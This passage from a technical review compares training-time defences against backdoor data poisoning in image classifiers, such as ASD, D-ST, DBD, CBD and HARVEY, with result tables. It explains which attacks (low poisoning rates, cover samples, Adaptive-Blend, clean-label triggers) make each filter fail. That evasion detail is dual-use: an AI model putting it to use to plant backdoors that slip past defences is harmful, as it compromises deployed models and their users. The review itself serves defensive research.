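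Suppose an easy cat image has a loss of 0.2 under the model and 0.1 under the copy. A hard cat image goes from 9 to 8.5, because one epoch is too short to learn an unusual picture. A cat image with the square and the label "aeroplane" also starts at 9, but it falls to 0.1, because the copy learns the same shortcut from thousands of other images. The drops are 0.1, 0.5 and 8.9, so a rule that selects small drops can keep both clean images and reject the poisoned one. Networks learn triggers quickly, which spoils low-loss selection in ordinary training, but here it helps to identify poisoned images, and the copy that learns the trigger is not deployed.

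The copy has to learn the trigger but not much else. If it trains for several epochs, it also learns the hard clean images, so their losses drop and they no longer enter the pool. If its learning rate is too low, the losses on easy images don't drop much either, and those images take the hard ones' places in the pool. ASD also updates only some of the copy's layers. When all of them were updated at a poisoning rate of 1%, the difference between clean and poisoned samples narrowed and more poisoned samples entered the clean pool.

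The main tests used a poisoning rate of 5%, except in the clean-label attack, which poisoned a quarter of the target class. They covered the four attacks from the DBD experiments, an attack that adds fake reflections, and an input-aware attack, which generates a different trigger for each image. The table gives average clean accuracy and ASR across the six attacks.

| Dataset | No defence | *Anti-Backdoor Learning* | DBD | ASD |
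|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.2% / 99.4% | 88.7% / 2.1% | 91.5% / 17.0% | 93.3% / 1.1% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 97.4% / 99.9% | 95.9% / 0.6% | 90.8% / 33.4% | 97.0% / 0.1% |
| ImageNet, 30 classes | 80.0% / 90.1% | 80.2% / 0.5% | 82.0% / 18.4% | 82.7% / 0.3% |
| VGGFace2 (faces) | 91.4% / 99.3% | 91.3% / 50.3% | 90.6% / 0.8% | 91.4% / 0.5% |

ASD had the lowest average ASR on all four datasets, and its accuracy was either higher than the undefended model's or within one percentage point of it. The comparison somewhat favoured *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, whose figures are the best from a search over settings for each attack, but it also favoured ASD, the only one of the three defences that had trusted images. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, ASD reached 93.8% accuracy.

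ASD depends heavily on those images. With only ten, one per class, the ASR was 99.1% for the blended attack and 99.7% for WaNet. With 50, the ASR was at most 10.4%. The method tolerates up to three poisoned images among the 100, but a fourth raised the ASR to 99.9% for the blended attack and 98.9% for the clean-label attack.

A defender who can't vet images could try to extract the trusted set from the suspect data. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) presents a method for this, Meta-Sift, which learns a weight for each sample and gives low weights to those that raise the loss on the rest of the selection. Its subsets contained no poison in any setting tested, while five simpler methods let some through in most settings. On GTSRB, it could select about 4,000 clean images when some labels had been deliberately falsified. ASD needs only 430 for that dataset's 43 classes, so Meta-Sift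 could be very selective and still supply enough.

### D-ST: ranking by how much the features move

Chen, Wu and Wang (2022), in *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples*, do not rely on loss at all. Their method, Distinguishment and Secure Training (D-ST), first trains a network on the poisoned data for a few epochs in the ordinary way and lets it learn the backdoor. It then rotates and distorts each training image and measures how far its features move:

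Δ(x) = ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²

Here f is the feature extractor, x is the image and x′ is its transformed version. Tilting a clean cat image changes its features somewhat. Tilting a cat image with a square changes them much more, because the backdoored network's features depended on the square instead of the cat. Once the transformation disturbs the square, the features move from the cluster of poisoned images to the region of ordinary cats.

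D-ST treats the 20% of samples with the smallest Δ as clean (10,000 images in the running example), the 5% with the largest Δ as poisoned (2,500), and the other 75% as uncertain (37,500). Even a perfect ranking would leave 2,500 poisoned images in the uncertain group, but D-ST never uses that group's labels.

It then discards the first network and trains a new extractor. For the uncertain and poisoned groups, the loss is the label-free one from SimCLR. For the clean group, it also pulls images with the same label together. Finally, D-ST trains a classifier by minimising

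(average cross-entropy on the clean group) − 0.001 · (average cross-entropy on the poisoned group)

The second term unlearns the poisoned labels, much as *Anti-Backdoor Learning* does.

At a poisoning rate of 10%, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 1.21% across seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and 0.05% across four on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy averaged 91.66% on CIFAR-10 and 67.79% on CIFAR-100. The highest ASR, 6.40%, came from a clean-label attack. An ablation on CIFAR-10 varied how much of the data had labels when the extractor was trained. With no labels, accuracy was 83% to 86%. With all the labels, it rose to 93% to 95%, but the ASR was above 98% for both clean-label attacks. With labels for only the cleanest fifth of the data, accuracy was 89% to 94% and both of those attacks failed.

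The ranking works only if the transformation disturbs the trigger more than the object. A trigger that looks much the same after rotation would presumably make the ranking less reliable. The fixed 5% is also too large when the poisoning rate is low. If an attacker poisons 1% of the data, at least four fifths of the supposedly poisoned group are clean, although the weight of 0.001 limits the damage from unlearning them.

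### Conflicting results for DBD

DBD's average ASRs of 17% to 33% in the comparison with ASD come from a few complete failures. Across CIFAR-10, GTSRB and ImageNet, four of the 18 attacks reached an ASR of 99.9% or 100%, one reached 9.8%, and the other 13 stayed below 1%. One failure was against the blended attack on ImageNet, for which Huang and colleagues had reported an ASR of 0.16% with the same type of pattern and the same poisoning rate.

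Chen and colleagues had even worse results with DBD. In their tests on CIFAR-10, six of the seven attacks reached an ASR above 99% and the seventh reached 75%. Their poisoning rate was 10%, twice that of the main DBD experiments, but this can't fully explain the results, because Huang and colleagues found that DBD still worked at 20%.

The two critical papers attribute the problem to different steps. According to *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, the risk comes from the second step, which trains the classifier on every label, including the attacker's. Chen and colleagues suspect that the loss failed to separate the samples. Their baseline, which trains an extractor with SimCLR and a classifier on all the labels (roughly the first two steps of DBD), suggests that both can happen. BadNets had an ASR of 2.60% against this baseline but 100% against full DBD. The backdoor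 therefore probably entered during the last step, when the whole network trained on a supposedly clean half that still contained poison. Two blended patterns already had an ASR above 99.9% against the baseline, so the features must have carried the trigger before selection. Cropping can remove a square in a corner, but every crop keeps part of a pattern that covers the whole image.

Clean accuracy gave no warning of these failures, since it was between 92.75% and 94.37% in the failed runs of Chen and colleagues.

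### What each method requires

| | DBD | ASD | D-ST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted images | None | 10 per class | None |
| Ranking | Loss on label-free features | Loss, then drop in loss under a copy | Movement of features under transformation |
| Labels used in the end | Lowest 50% | Lowest 50% | Lowest 20% |
| When it selects | Every epoch | Every epoch | Once, before the final training |

Researchers use "adaptive" in two senses for such splits. Zhao and Wressnegger call the split in DBD fixed because it always keeps the same share of the data, while the ASD paper calls it adaptive because the members of that share can change after every epoch. Once ASD's own pool reaches half the dataset, its members can still change but its size cannot. A fixed share is safe when it is well below the true share of clean data, but it discards correct labels. In the running example, a half with no poisoned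 images would contain 25,000 of the 45,000 clean images, and the other 20,000 would have to be used without their labels. Accuracy then depends heavily on which half is chosen, which is why ASD tries to include hard images.

ASD is much faster than DBD, though the gap is smaller than in the ASD paper's own comparison. That paper reports times on CIFAR-10 of 9,990 seconds for ASD, 45,850 for DBD and 3,200 for *Anti-Backdoor Learning*. But it ran DBD's self-supervised stage for 1,000 epochs, while Huang and colleagues use 100. If that stage's time is proportional to the number of epochs, DBD would take about 18,850 seconds with 100 epochs, a little under twice as long as ASD. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* reports 26,971 seconds for DBD and 7,293 for ASD, a ratio of 3.7.

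The temporary copy adds little to this time. ASD took 2,490 seconds for the 30 epochs without it and 2,520 seconds with it. The same split also speeds up DBD. When the split replaced the ordinary ranking after ten epochs of the last step, DBD needed 25 epochs instead of 190 and still had an accuracy above 91% and an ASR below 4%.

A defender may not need to recover so much of the clean data. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* selects a smaller subset that is informative enough to train an accurate model, which also leaves fewer chances to include a poisoned image. The method trains a network on the whole dataset and, in each epoch, measures the entropy of its prediction for every image, −Σₖ p(k|x) · log p(k|x), which is high when the probability is spread across classes. It averages these values over many epochs and keeps the images with the highest averages. Triggered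 images rank low because the entropy of their predictions soon falls. Averaging is essential because the gap between clean and poisoned images shrinks towards the end of training, and a ranking from a single late epoch often let in many poisoned samples. The selected images are ones that an ordinary low-loss rule would reject, and the total time is close to that of one normal training run.

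## Training a second network to recognise the poison

A network that has learned a backdoor reacts differently to triggered images than to ordinary ones, so a defender can use it to find the triggered ones. ASD does this with a copy that it keeps for one epoch. Three other defences deliberately train a backdoored network and use it for much longer. Victim and Beneficiary uses this network to filter the data and later to correct labels. Causality-inspired Backdoor Defense (CBD) trains a clean network to have as little as possible in common with the backdoored one. HARVEY retrains the backdoored network over 20 rounds until it responds to little except the trigger.

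### Victim and Beneficiary

Zhu and colleagues sort samples by the entropy of the Victim's predictions. Entropy measures only how sure the network is, so unlike the loss it does not depend on the label. If the Victim gives "aeroplane" a probability of 0.99 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine classes, the entropy is about 0.08. If it gives 0.5 to "cat", 0.3 to "dog" and 0.2 to "frog", the entropy is about 1.03. The method rescales the entropies to between 0 and 1, then treats samples below a threshold as suspicious and the rest as credible.

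Training has three stages:

1. The Victim trains on the whole dataset for one epoch, and after that only on the samples it currently marks as suspicious. On CIFAR-10, this warm-up takes three epochs, while the threshold falls from 1 to 0.2.
2. The Beneficiary trains on the credible samples for 100 epochs. The Victim trains again every five epochs, which also updates the split.
3. The Beneficiary trains for another 100 epochs on the credible samples and on the suspicious images, whose original labels the method throws away.

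Training the Victim only on suspicious samples strengthens the backdoor and delays the learning of clean images. But the Victim gradually learns the clean images too, and as their entropy slowly falls, the credible set shrinks. The method therefore updates the Victim only every five epochs.

The credible set still contains some poison. To weaken it, Zhu and colleagues add AttentionMix, which finds the region of an image where the network's last feature maps are most active and blends it with the same region of another image. It also mixes the labels, so a cat blended with a dog might be labelled 61% cat and 39% dog. The most active region of a poisoned image is probably the trigger, and blending damages it.

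In the third stage, the Beneficiary relabels the suspicious images. If it has learned the backdoor, it will again label a cat with a square as "aeroplane". The method therefore subtracts the Victim's predicted probabilities from the new label and sets negative results to 0. If the Victim gives "aeroplane" a probability of 0.95, only 0.05 of that label remains, and the image has almost no influence on training. If the Beneficiary correctly predicts "cat" and the Victim gives "cat" a probability of perhaps 0.01, 0.99 of the label remains. A genuine aeroplane presumably loses much of its label too, since the Victim tends to predict "aeroplane".

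At a poisoning rate of 10%, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 0.17% and 1.13% in seven tests on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy at about 94%. On 12 classes of ImageNet, the highest of four ASRs was 1.92%. The ablation on CIFAR-10 shows that the filter contributes little to these results.

| ASR on CIFAR-10 | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Input-aware | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 99.76% | 95.84% | 95.18% | 96.93% |
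| Filter only | 10.01% | 76.70% | 90.97% | 93.04% | 2.70% |
| With AttentionMix | 0.42% | 1.42% | 25.16% | 50.01% | 2.09% |
| With relabelled suspicious images | 1.21% | 1.52% | 1.23% | 28.79% | 3.29% |
| With the Victim's predictions subtracted from the new labels | 1.00% | 0.73% | 0.61% | 1.43% | 1.06% |
| The same subtraction for credible samples | 0.62% | 0.63% | 0.54% | 1.13% | 1.01% |

Filtering alone failed against three of the five attacks because it left enough poisoned samples in the credible set to plant the backdoor. Relabelling helped greatly against WaNet but slightly raised the attack success rate for three other attacks, as one would expect if a partly backdoored Beneficiary gives some images the target label. Subtracting the Victim's predictions corrected this.

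Zhu and colleagues also report that AttentionMix works better than three existing ways of mixing images. That comparison is hard to rely on for WaNet and the input-aware attack, because under each of the three alternatives the two attacks have identical clean accuracies and identical or nearly identical ASRs, which looks like a copying error.

### CBD: a clean network that avoids what the first one learned

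CBD doesn't divide the data. *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the attack as a confounder, a common cause that makes two things appear related. The attacker adds the square to the image and also sets the label, so the square predicts the label although it has nothing to do with what the picture shows. Statisticians can correct for a known confounder by calculating its effect separately for each value, but here that would require knowing which images are poisoned.

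CBD instead trains a first network on all the data for about five epochs and then freezes it. By that time, its loss on the poisoned images is close to zero, while it is still far from fitting the clean ones. A second network then trains on the same data. Let Z be the activity of its last layer before the output, R the activity of the same layer in the frozen network, X the image and Y the label. The second network's training aims to minimise

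β · I(Z; X) − I(Z; Y) + I(Z; R)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another and is zero if they are independent. The first term, weighted by β, penalises unnecessary detail about the image in the network's features. The second term rewards information about the label. The third penalises any information the two networks' features share, which should include the response to the trigger.

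Nobody can compute these terms directly for such a network, so CBD uses substitutes. It penalises large values in Z, gives each sample its own weight in the cross-entropy, and trains a small extra network, the discriminator, to help keep Z independent of R. Only the second network is deployed.

The frozen network has to learn the trigger and very little else. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it may also learn some genuine features, in which case the third term pushes the clean network away from useful information. If its training stops too early, it may miss a trigger that takes longer to learn. They suggest this is why WaNet had the highest ASR on CIFAR-10, 4.24%.

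They choose between three, five and eight epochs by accuracy on held-out parts of the training set. This criterion is awkward because accuracy on clean samples does not reveal a backdoor, and if the held-out part contains poisoned samples, predicting the attacker's label counts as correct.

In the developers' own tests at a 10% poisoning rate, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 1.60% on CIFAR-10, 1.82% on GTSRB and 0.91% on a subset of ImageNet. Training took only 11% to 17% longer than without a defence. The defence also worked over a wide range of poisoning rates. Across four attacks on CIFAR-10, the ASR was at most 1.13% when 1% of the data was poisoned and at most 8.75% when half was.

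Zhao and Wressnegger could not fully reproduce CBD's results on CIFAR-10, although they used the same type of small network, poisoning rate and choice of epochs. Five of their six attacks had an ASR of 2% or less, but the blended attack reached 85.12%, compared with 1.96% in the original paper. Differences in the blended pattern may explain part of the gap. CBD did worse on GTSRB, where the ASR averaged 23% with the small network and 32% with a larger one. They suggest that traffic signs are easy enough for the first network to quickly learn the clean task as well as the backdoor, which leaves little contrast between the two networks.

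### How HARVEY works

HARVEY spends more effort on the backdoored network and then uses it to split the dataset. The defender needs no trusted images and doesn't have to guess the poisoning rate. The method has four stages:

1. **Initial split.** An ordinary network trains on the whole dataset for 20 epochs. The half of the samples with the lowest reverse cross-entropy becomes the suspect set, and the other half becomes the benign set.
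2. **Learning the backdoor.** HARVEY discards the first network and starts a new reference network. In each of 20 rounds, this network trains on suspect samples for ten epochs and unlearns the benign set for one. HARVEY then splits the whole dataset again, putting every sample with a reverse cross-entropy below C/2 into the suspect set. The half of that set with the lowest values provides the training samples for the next round.
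3. **Recovering clean samples.** HARVEY applies the reference network from the first round to the final suspect set and moves the samples with a high reverse cross-entropy back to the benign set.
4. **Final training.** A new network trains on the benign set for 100 epochs with ordinary cross-entropy. HARVEY discards the rest of the data.

In the running example, the initial suspect set has 25,000 images. If it includes all 5,000 poisoned ones, its poisoning rate is 20%, twice that of the original data. A network trained on it learns the backdoor more strongly, so the next split can be more accurate. Each round builds on the last, and the split stabilises after about ten.

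To train on the suspect samples, HARVEY uses local gradient ascent from *Anti-Backdoor Learning* but sets the threshold γ to 0.01 instead of 0.5. Training then raises the loss again once the network gives a label a probability above 99%. This is meant to stop the network from memorising the clean images among the suspects.

The unlearning step minimises

−λ · CE, with λ = 0.01

over the benign samples that the network classifies correctly, so it makes the network worse at the clean task. Without this step, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 93% to between 81% and 88% across four attacks, and the ASR rose to as much as 8.14%. The suspect set contains many clean images, and a reference network that trains on them without unlearning any others learns to recognise clean images too. It then gives them a low loss, and HARVEY throws them away.

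Some classes could disappear from the training samples for the next round. HARVEY prevents this by adding low-loss samples until every class has at least 1% of its original number.

By the last round, the reference network has become so biased towards the backdoor that most of the genuine aeroplanes are also in the suspect set. This would make sense if nearly all its training samples are labelled "aeroplane", because that answer would then almost always be correct. The network from the first round has seen a broader mixture of classes and is better at separating genuine aeroplanes from triggered images. Using the network from round nine instead lowered the final accuracy but did not affect the removal of the backdoor.

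HARVEY is very sensitive to its settings. Raising λ from 0.01 to 0.015 either reduced accuracy or ruined the split, depending on the attack. Setting γ to 0.02 worsened the split for WaNet and the input-aware attack. A defender who doesn't know which samples are poisoned has no direct way to tune either setting.

### What the C/2 threshold means

Reverse cross-entropy is C · (1 − p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the sample's label. It is below C/2 exactly when p is above 0.5, so HARVEY treats a sample as suspect if the reference network gives its label a probability above 0.5. The constant C, and the tiny number ε from which it comes, do not affect which samples are suspect.

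The printed settings do not quite match this. Zhao and Wressnegger state that ε is 10⁻⁵ and C/2 is about 4.6052. But C is −log ε, which is 11.51 for that ε, so C/2 should be 5.76. The printed value would be correct for an ε of 10⁻⁴. A program using both printed values would treat samples as suspect only when p was above 0.6. This probably changes few decisions, since a strongly backdoored network gives most labels a probability near 0 or 1, but anyone reimplementing HARVEY can avoid the discrepancy by using p = 0.5 or checking the released code.

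The same reasoning casts doubt on the special role of reverse cross-entropy. HARVEY uses it only to rank and split samples, and does all its training with ordinary cross-entropy. A cross-entropy threshold of log 2, or about 0.69, would produce the same split as the reverse cross-entropy threshold of C/2.

Zhao and Wressnegger tested ordinary cross-entropy with a threshold of 5.0, which corresponds to a p of about 0.007, so a sample counted as suspect even if the network gave its label a probability of 1%. HARVEY then discarded far too many clean images, and accuracy fell to between 84% and 90%. With symmetric cross-entropy, a threshold of 5.0 corresponds to a p of roughly one half, and accuracy was between 90% and 93%. The choice of threshold seems to explain most of the difference. Zhao and Wressnegger point out that tuning a threshold requires knowing which samples are poisoned, but an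 ordinary cross-entropy threshold of log 2, where p is one half, would need no tuning. The advantage of reverse cross-entropy is that its fixed range makes the midpoint an obvious threshold.

### Results against four other defences

The main experiments covered six attacks: BadNets, a Trojan attack with an optimised patch, a blended pattern, a clean-label attack, the input-aware attack and WaNet. The poisoning rate was 10% for all but the clean-label attack, which poisoned half of the target class on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and all of it on the 200-class Tiny-ImageNet. Zhao and Wressnegger compared HARVEY with *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, DBD, D-ST and CBD, none of which needs trusted images. For *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, they used the best of several settings for each attack.

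The table gives average clean accuracy and average ASR over the six attacks. WRN-16-1 is a small network, and the two ResNets are larger. The averages were calculated from the individual results because some of the printed averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 do not match those results.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy without defence | *Anti-Backdoor Learning* | DBD | D-ST | CBD | HARVEY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
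| CIFAR-10, WRN-16-1 | 89.8% | 82.8% / 5.5% | 69.3% / 39.3% | 87.3% / 82.9% | 85.9% / 15.0% | 88.9% / 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.8% | 88.6% / 11.9% | 91.8% / 68.8% | 92.5% / 29.6% | 89.9% / 18.5% | 93.5% / 0.8% |
| GTSRB, WRN-16-1 | 96.7% | 94.1% / 7.8% | 72.9% / 21.2% | 93.5% / 33.9% | 90.8% / 23.0% | 96.8% / 0.2% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 97.3% | 93.3% / 34.8% | 92.0% / 33.3% | 92.3% / 18.4% | 79.3% / 31.6% | 96.6% / 0.0% |
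| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 57.0% | 47.2% / 17.0% | 51.4% / 100% | 56.1% / 20.7% | 50.9% / 3.3% | 57.1% / 0.1% |

The highest attack success rate (ASR) against HARVEY in these experiments was 1.83%, for the Trojan attack on the small network. Zhao and Wressnegger describe this as a worst case below 2%. In their additional tests, WaNet slightly exceeded 2% twice, reaching 2.15% on VGG11 and 2.57% when the attacker also added copies of a clean image. All other ASRs on VGG11 and two further architectures were below 1.3%.

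HARVEY took 0.95 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.52 for ordinary training. The paper's measurements show that it was slower than *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (0.56 hours) and CBD (0.60), although the text describes it as slightly faster than both. The 20 rounds account for nearly half of HARVEY's time. D-ST needed 1.76 hours and DBD 19.25, though DBD again ran with 1,000 epochs of self-supervised training.

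### Is poison easier to recognise than clean data?

Zhao and Wressnegger argue that HARVEY works because poisoned samples are easier to recognise than clean ones. A network only has to learn a trigger to recognise poisoned samples, whereas for clean ones it has to learn what cats, trucks and eight other classes look like. If this is right, a small network should recognise poisoned samples as well as a large one.

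HARVEY's results fit this prediction. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 99.7% of the poisoned samples on average with both the small and the larger network. D-ST flagged 39% with the small network and 85% with the larger one. After HARVEY's split, at most 0.17% of the remaining CIFAR-10 data was poisoned in any test.

The comparison is less direct than it looks, however. D-ST also ranks its samples with a network that has learned the backdoor, so its poor results don't show that recognising clean data is hard. DBD does try to recognise clean data, but it flagged slightly more of the poison with the small network (66%) than with the larger one (60%), which doesn't follow from the argument. Zhao and Wressnegger also compare F1 scores, which combine the share of poison a method catches with the share of flagged samples that are poisoned. DBD always flags half the dataset, so at a 10% poisoning rate even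 a perfect ranking would give it an F1 score of 33%.

HARVEY's high detection rate also depends on flagging many clean images. For the five dirty-label attacks on ResNet-18, the final suspect set included roughly 1,700 to 4,000 of the 45,000 clean images in CIFAR-10. The final network lost little accuracy because it still had more than 40,000 images to learn from.

*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* provides stronger evidence against the general argument. Zhao and Wressnegger retested their own method and several others, using a 5% poisoning rate for most attacks and repeating each CIFAR-10 experiment with five random seeds. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR).

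| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Victim and Beneficiary | CBD | HARVEY |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.9% | 20.2% | 1.1% |
| Blended | 0.9% | 47.2% | 0.9% |
| Clean-label | 1.1% | 14.7% | 0.5% |
| Input-aware | 13.9% | 8.4% | 2.0% |
| WaNet | 1.1% | 48.2% | 1.8% |
| Invisible, different for each image | 0.6% | 83.1% | 1.3% |
| Low-frequency | 57.3% | 69.4% | 39.6% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 96.0% | 60.4% | 75.4% |

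A low-frequency trigger changes gradually across the image and has no sharp edges. Adaptive-Blend, the attack by Qi and colleagues, uses cover samples and weakened triggers. HARVEY's original experiments included neither. On the attacks those experiments did include, HARVEY again performed well on CIFAR-10.

Adaptive-Blend undermines the assumption that poisoned images are easy to learn. Its cover samples force the reference network to use the rest of the picture as well as the trigger pattern, which makes learning the backdoor more like learning the clean task. The poisoned images then no longer have a distinctively low loss.

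The low-frequency result depended heavily on chance. The attack's ASR against HARVEY had a standard deviation of 51 percentage points across the five seeds, which was larger than the average. This would happen if the attack succeeded almost completely in two runs and failed in the other three. A defender who trains once wouldn't know whether the attack had succeeded. On Tiny-ImageNet, the same attack had an average ASR of 79.3% against HARVEY.

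The failures were more frequent on GTSRB, where the average ASR was 65.2% for Victim and Beneficiary, 67.2% for CBD and 25.6% for HARVEY. HARVEY's average mostly reflects two failures, against the low-frequency attack (99.8%) and Adaptive-Blend (96.7%). Victim and Beneficiary failed against most of the attacks, including the ordinary blended pattern. The retest did not examine the cause, but the Victim may become confident about clean traffic signs nearly as soon as about triggered ones, in which case low entropy would no longer distinguish the poisoned samples.

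Defences that try to learn clean features first can also fail. DBD held Adaptive-Blend to 6.1% on CIFAR-10, far below the three methods in the table, but the same attack reached 80.3% on GTSRB and 98.7% on Tiny-ImageNet. Poison seems easier to recognise when all the poisoned samples share a pattern that the network can learn quickly and that clean labels do not contradict, but an attacker can avoid both conditions.

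### Low poisoning rates and unpoisoned data

HARVEY's first split always marks half the dataset as suspect, so its starting signal is weaker when less of the data is poisoned. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the 25,000 suspects can include at most 500 poisoned images, or 2%. The network also learns the backdoor more slowly at low poisoning rates, as the loss curves in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* showed.

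Zhao and Wressnegger nevertheless report that HARVEY removed the backdoor and preserved accuracy at rates below 10% in tests with BadNets, the blended pattern, the input-aware attack and WaNet. HARVEY also handles these four attacks well at higher rates. The retest at 5% supports the claim for the same attacks on CIFAR-10, but HARVEY was not retested at 1%. At 20%, HARVEY kept the ASR at or below 1.64%, while accuracy fell to between 89.6% and 92.1%.

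A defence also has to work on clean data, since the defender usually can't tell beforehand whether the data is poisoned. When it isn't, HARVEY's reference network has no backdoor to learn, and every sample it discards is clean. In the original tests, this lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the dataset and network. The retest gives figures for all three defences.

| Accuracy after training on unpoisoned data | Ordinary training | Victim and Beneficiary | CBD | HARVEY |
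|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 94.2% | 92.9% | 93.8% |
| GTSRB | 98.4% | 92.5% | 80.5% | 98.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 62.2% | 58.9% | 51.0% | 60.9% |

CBD lost 18 points on GTSRB, but Zhang and colleagues measured a loss of 1.2 points there with a smaller network. When the data is clean, the frozen network learns only from genuine features in its few epochs, and CBD then trains the second network to avoid those features.

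## Checking the selection: when poisoned samples stay in

A defender can't measure how well a filter has worked without knowing which of the samples it kept are poisoned. Researchers can measure this because they poison the data themselves. Their tests show that the success of most filters depends on choices the attacker makes, such as how many samples to poison, whether to add cover samples and whether to falsify labels.

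### Why the signals fail

A network learns a trigger quickly when many samples push its weights in the same direction. At a poisoning rate of 10%, a mini-batch of 128 images contains about 13 poisoned ones, so nearly every training step strengthens the link between the square and "aeroplane". At 0.3%, a poisoned image appears only once in every two or three mini-batches. The loss on poisoned images then falls more slowly in the early epochs, when loss-based filters select samples. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* found that the gap between the average clean loss and the average poisoned loss in the first epochs shrank as the poisoning rate fell.

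When the poisoning rate is low, even a small share of the clean images can also outnumber the poisoned ones. At 0.3%, CIFAR-10 contains 150 poisoned images. If just 1% of the clean images have losses as low as those of the poisoned ones, that is about 500 images, more than three for every poisoned one.

Cover samples slow the learning in a different way, because the square alone no longer determines the label. If there is one cover sample for every poisoned one, a network that uses only the square can give "aeroplane" a probability of about 0.5 at best, which leaves a loss of 0.69 on each poisoned image.

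In *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Guo and colleagues checked this by training a network for ten epochs and ranking the samples by loss. They measured the chance that a random poisoned sample had a lower loss than a random clean one. With cover samples, this chance was below 50%, so the network had fitted the clean images first. Without them, it was above 50%, but it dropped when the poisoning rate was very low. Cover samples were originally meant to make poisoned and clean images harder to separate by their features, but they also help the attacker by slowing the learning of poisoned images.

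In a clean-label attack, the network can learn to classify a poisoned aeroplane image from the wings as well as from the trigger, so the image's loss need not stand out. But at a poisoning rate of 5%, half of the target class carries the trigger, and the network learns it quickly even though the wings would be enough. In tests by Guo and colleagues, two loss-based filters caught more than 90% of such samples. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) is therefore too sweeping about loss-based filters when it concludes that most training-time defences remain largely ineffective against clean-label and other stealthy attacks, because the poisoned samples look statistically normal.

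Clean-label poison does more damage to methods that avoid using the labels. Guo and colleagues used a faint high-frequency pattern that covers the whole image and survives cropping and rotation. DBD's label-free training makes the features of two altered versions of an image similar, and since both versions contain the pattern, it can become part of the features. Every training image with the pattern also shows an aeroplane, so training can link the pattern to aeroplanes without labels. D-ST has a related weakness because it relies on transformations to disturb the trigger.

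### Eight defences at 5% and 0.3%

Guo and colleagues tested eight existing defences on CIFAR-10 against three attacks. The first stamps a 6×6 pattern in the corner and falsifies the labels, the second is Adaptive-Blend with cover samples, and the third is the clean-label attack with the high-frequency pattern. The table gives the true and false positive rates, in per cent, for six of the defences and the researchers' own method, PGRL.

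| TPR / FPR | Corner pattern, 5% | Corner pattern, 0.3% | Cover samples, 5% | Cover samples, 0.3% | Clean-label, 5% | Clean-label, 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Anti-Backdoor Learning* | 95 / 1 | 2 / 5 | 0 / 5 | 0 / 5 | 93 / 1 | 1 / 5 |
| ASD | 100 / 47 | 12 / 50 | 39 / 51 | 33 / 50 | 91 / 49 | 62 / 49 |
| DBD | 99 / 47 | 100 / 49 | 97 / 47 | 100 / 50 | 30 / 51 | 64 / 49 |
| D-ST | 100 / 8 | 100 / 7 | 29 / 27 | 21 / 19 | 30 / 18 | 91 / 80 |
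| Victim and Beneficiary | 100 / 19 | 65 / 36 | 5 / 25 | 8 / 45 | 100 / 41 | 100 / 48 |
| Confusion training | 100 / 23 | 100 / 41 | 91 / 62 | 64 / 69 | 100 / 56 | 73 / 67 |
| PGRL | 99 / 2 | 100 / 3 | 96 / 3 | 86 / 2 | 93 / 3 | 93 / 3 |

A filter that flagged samples at random would flag poisoned and clean samples at equal rates. Against the clean-label attack at 0.3% poisoning, D-ST flagged 91% of the poisoned images, but it also flagged 80% of the clean ones. ASD and DBD flag about half the dataset by design, though they discard only the labels of those images.

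In every test, *Anti-Backdoor Learning* isolated the 2,500 images with the lowest losses, 5% of the 50,000. Against the corner pattern at a 5% poisoning rate, it missed 125 of the 2,500 poisoned images. At 0.3%, it missed 147 of the 150, and nearly all the images it isolated were clean. It caught three poisoned images at that rate, while a random draw of 2,500 images would have caught seven or eight. With cover samples, it caught almost none at either rate.

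A related method, PIPD, starts with the images that *Anti-Backdoor Learning* isolates, then uses the network's activations to refine the selection. *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (2023), which introduced PIPD, reports TPRs of at least 98% and FPRs below 1.3% at poisoning rates from 5% to 30%. For the corner pattern, Guo and colleagues found a TPR of 95% at a 5% poisoning rate and zero at 0.3%. The method evidently stops working somewhere between those two rates, but the PIPD paper reports no results below 5%.

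ASD did far worse than chance against the corner pattern at a 0.3% poisoning rate, putting 88% of the poisoned images in its clean pool. Its final split relies on a temporary copy of the model learning the trigger within one epoch. With 150 poisoned images the copy probably doesn't learn it, so the losses on those images hardly drop and they look like clean images that are hard to classify. Cover samples would have the same effect.

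Victim and Beneficiary flagged every clean-label poisoned sample at both rates, but the final model still had the backdoor. The method replaces the flagged images' labels with predicted ones. The sensible prediction for a poisoned aeroplane is "aeroplane", which restores the attacker's link between the trigger and that class. A good TPR therefore protects the model only if the flagged images stay out of training or return in a form that doesn't teach it the trigger.

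The eighth defence, CBD, has no detection step, so it has no rates to report. It failed under the same conditions as the other methods that rely on a network fitting the poisoned samples first.

### PGRL: ten trusted images per class

Prototype-Guided Robust Learning (PGRL) combines two checks that fail in different situations. Both use ten trusted images per class, or 100 for CIFAR-10. The network trains only on these images for the first five of its 55 epochs.

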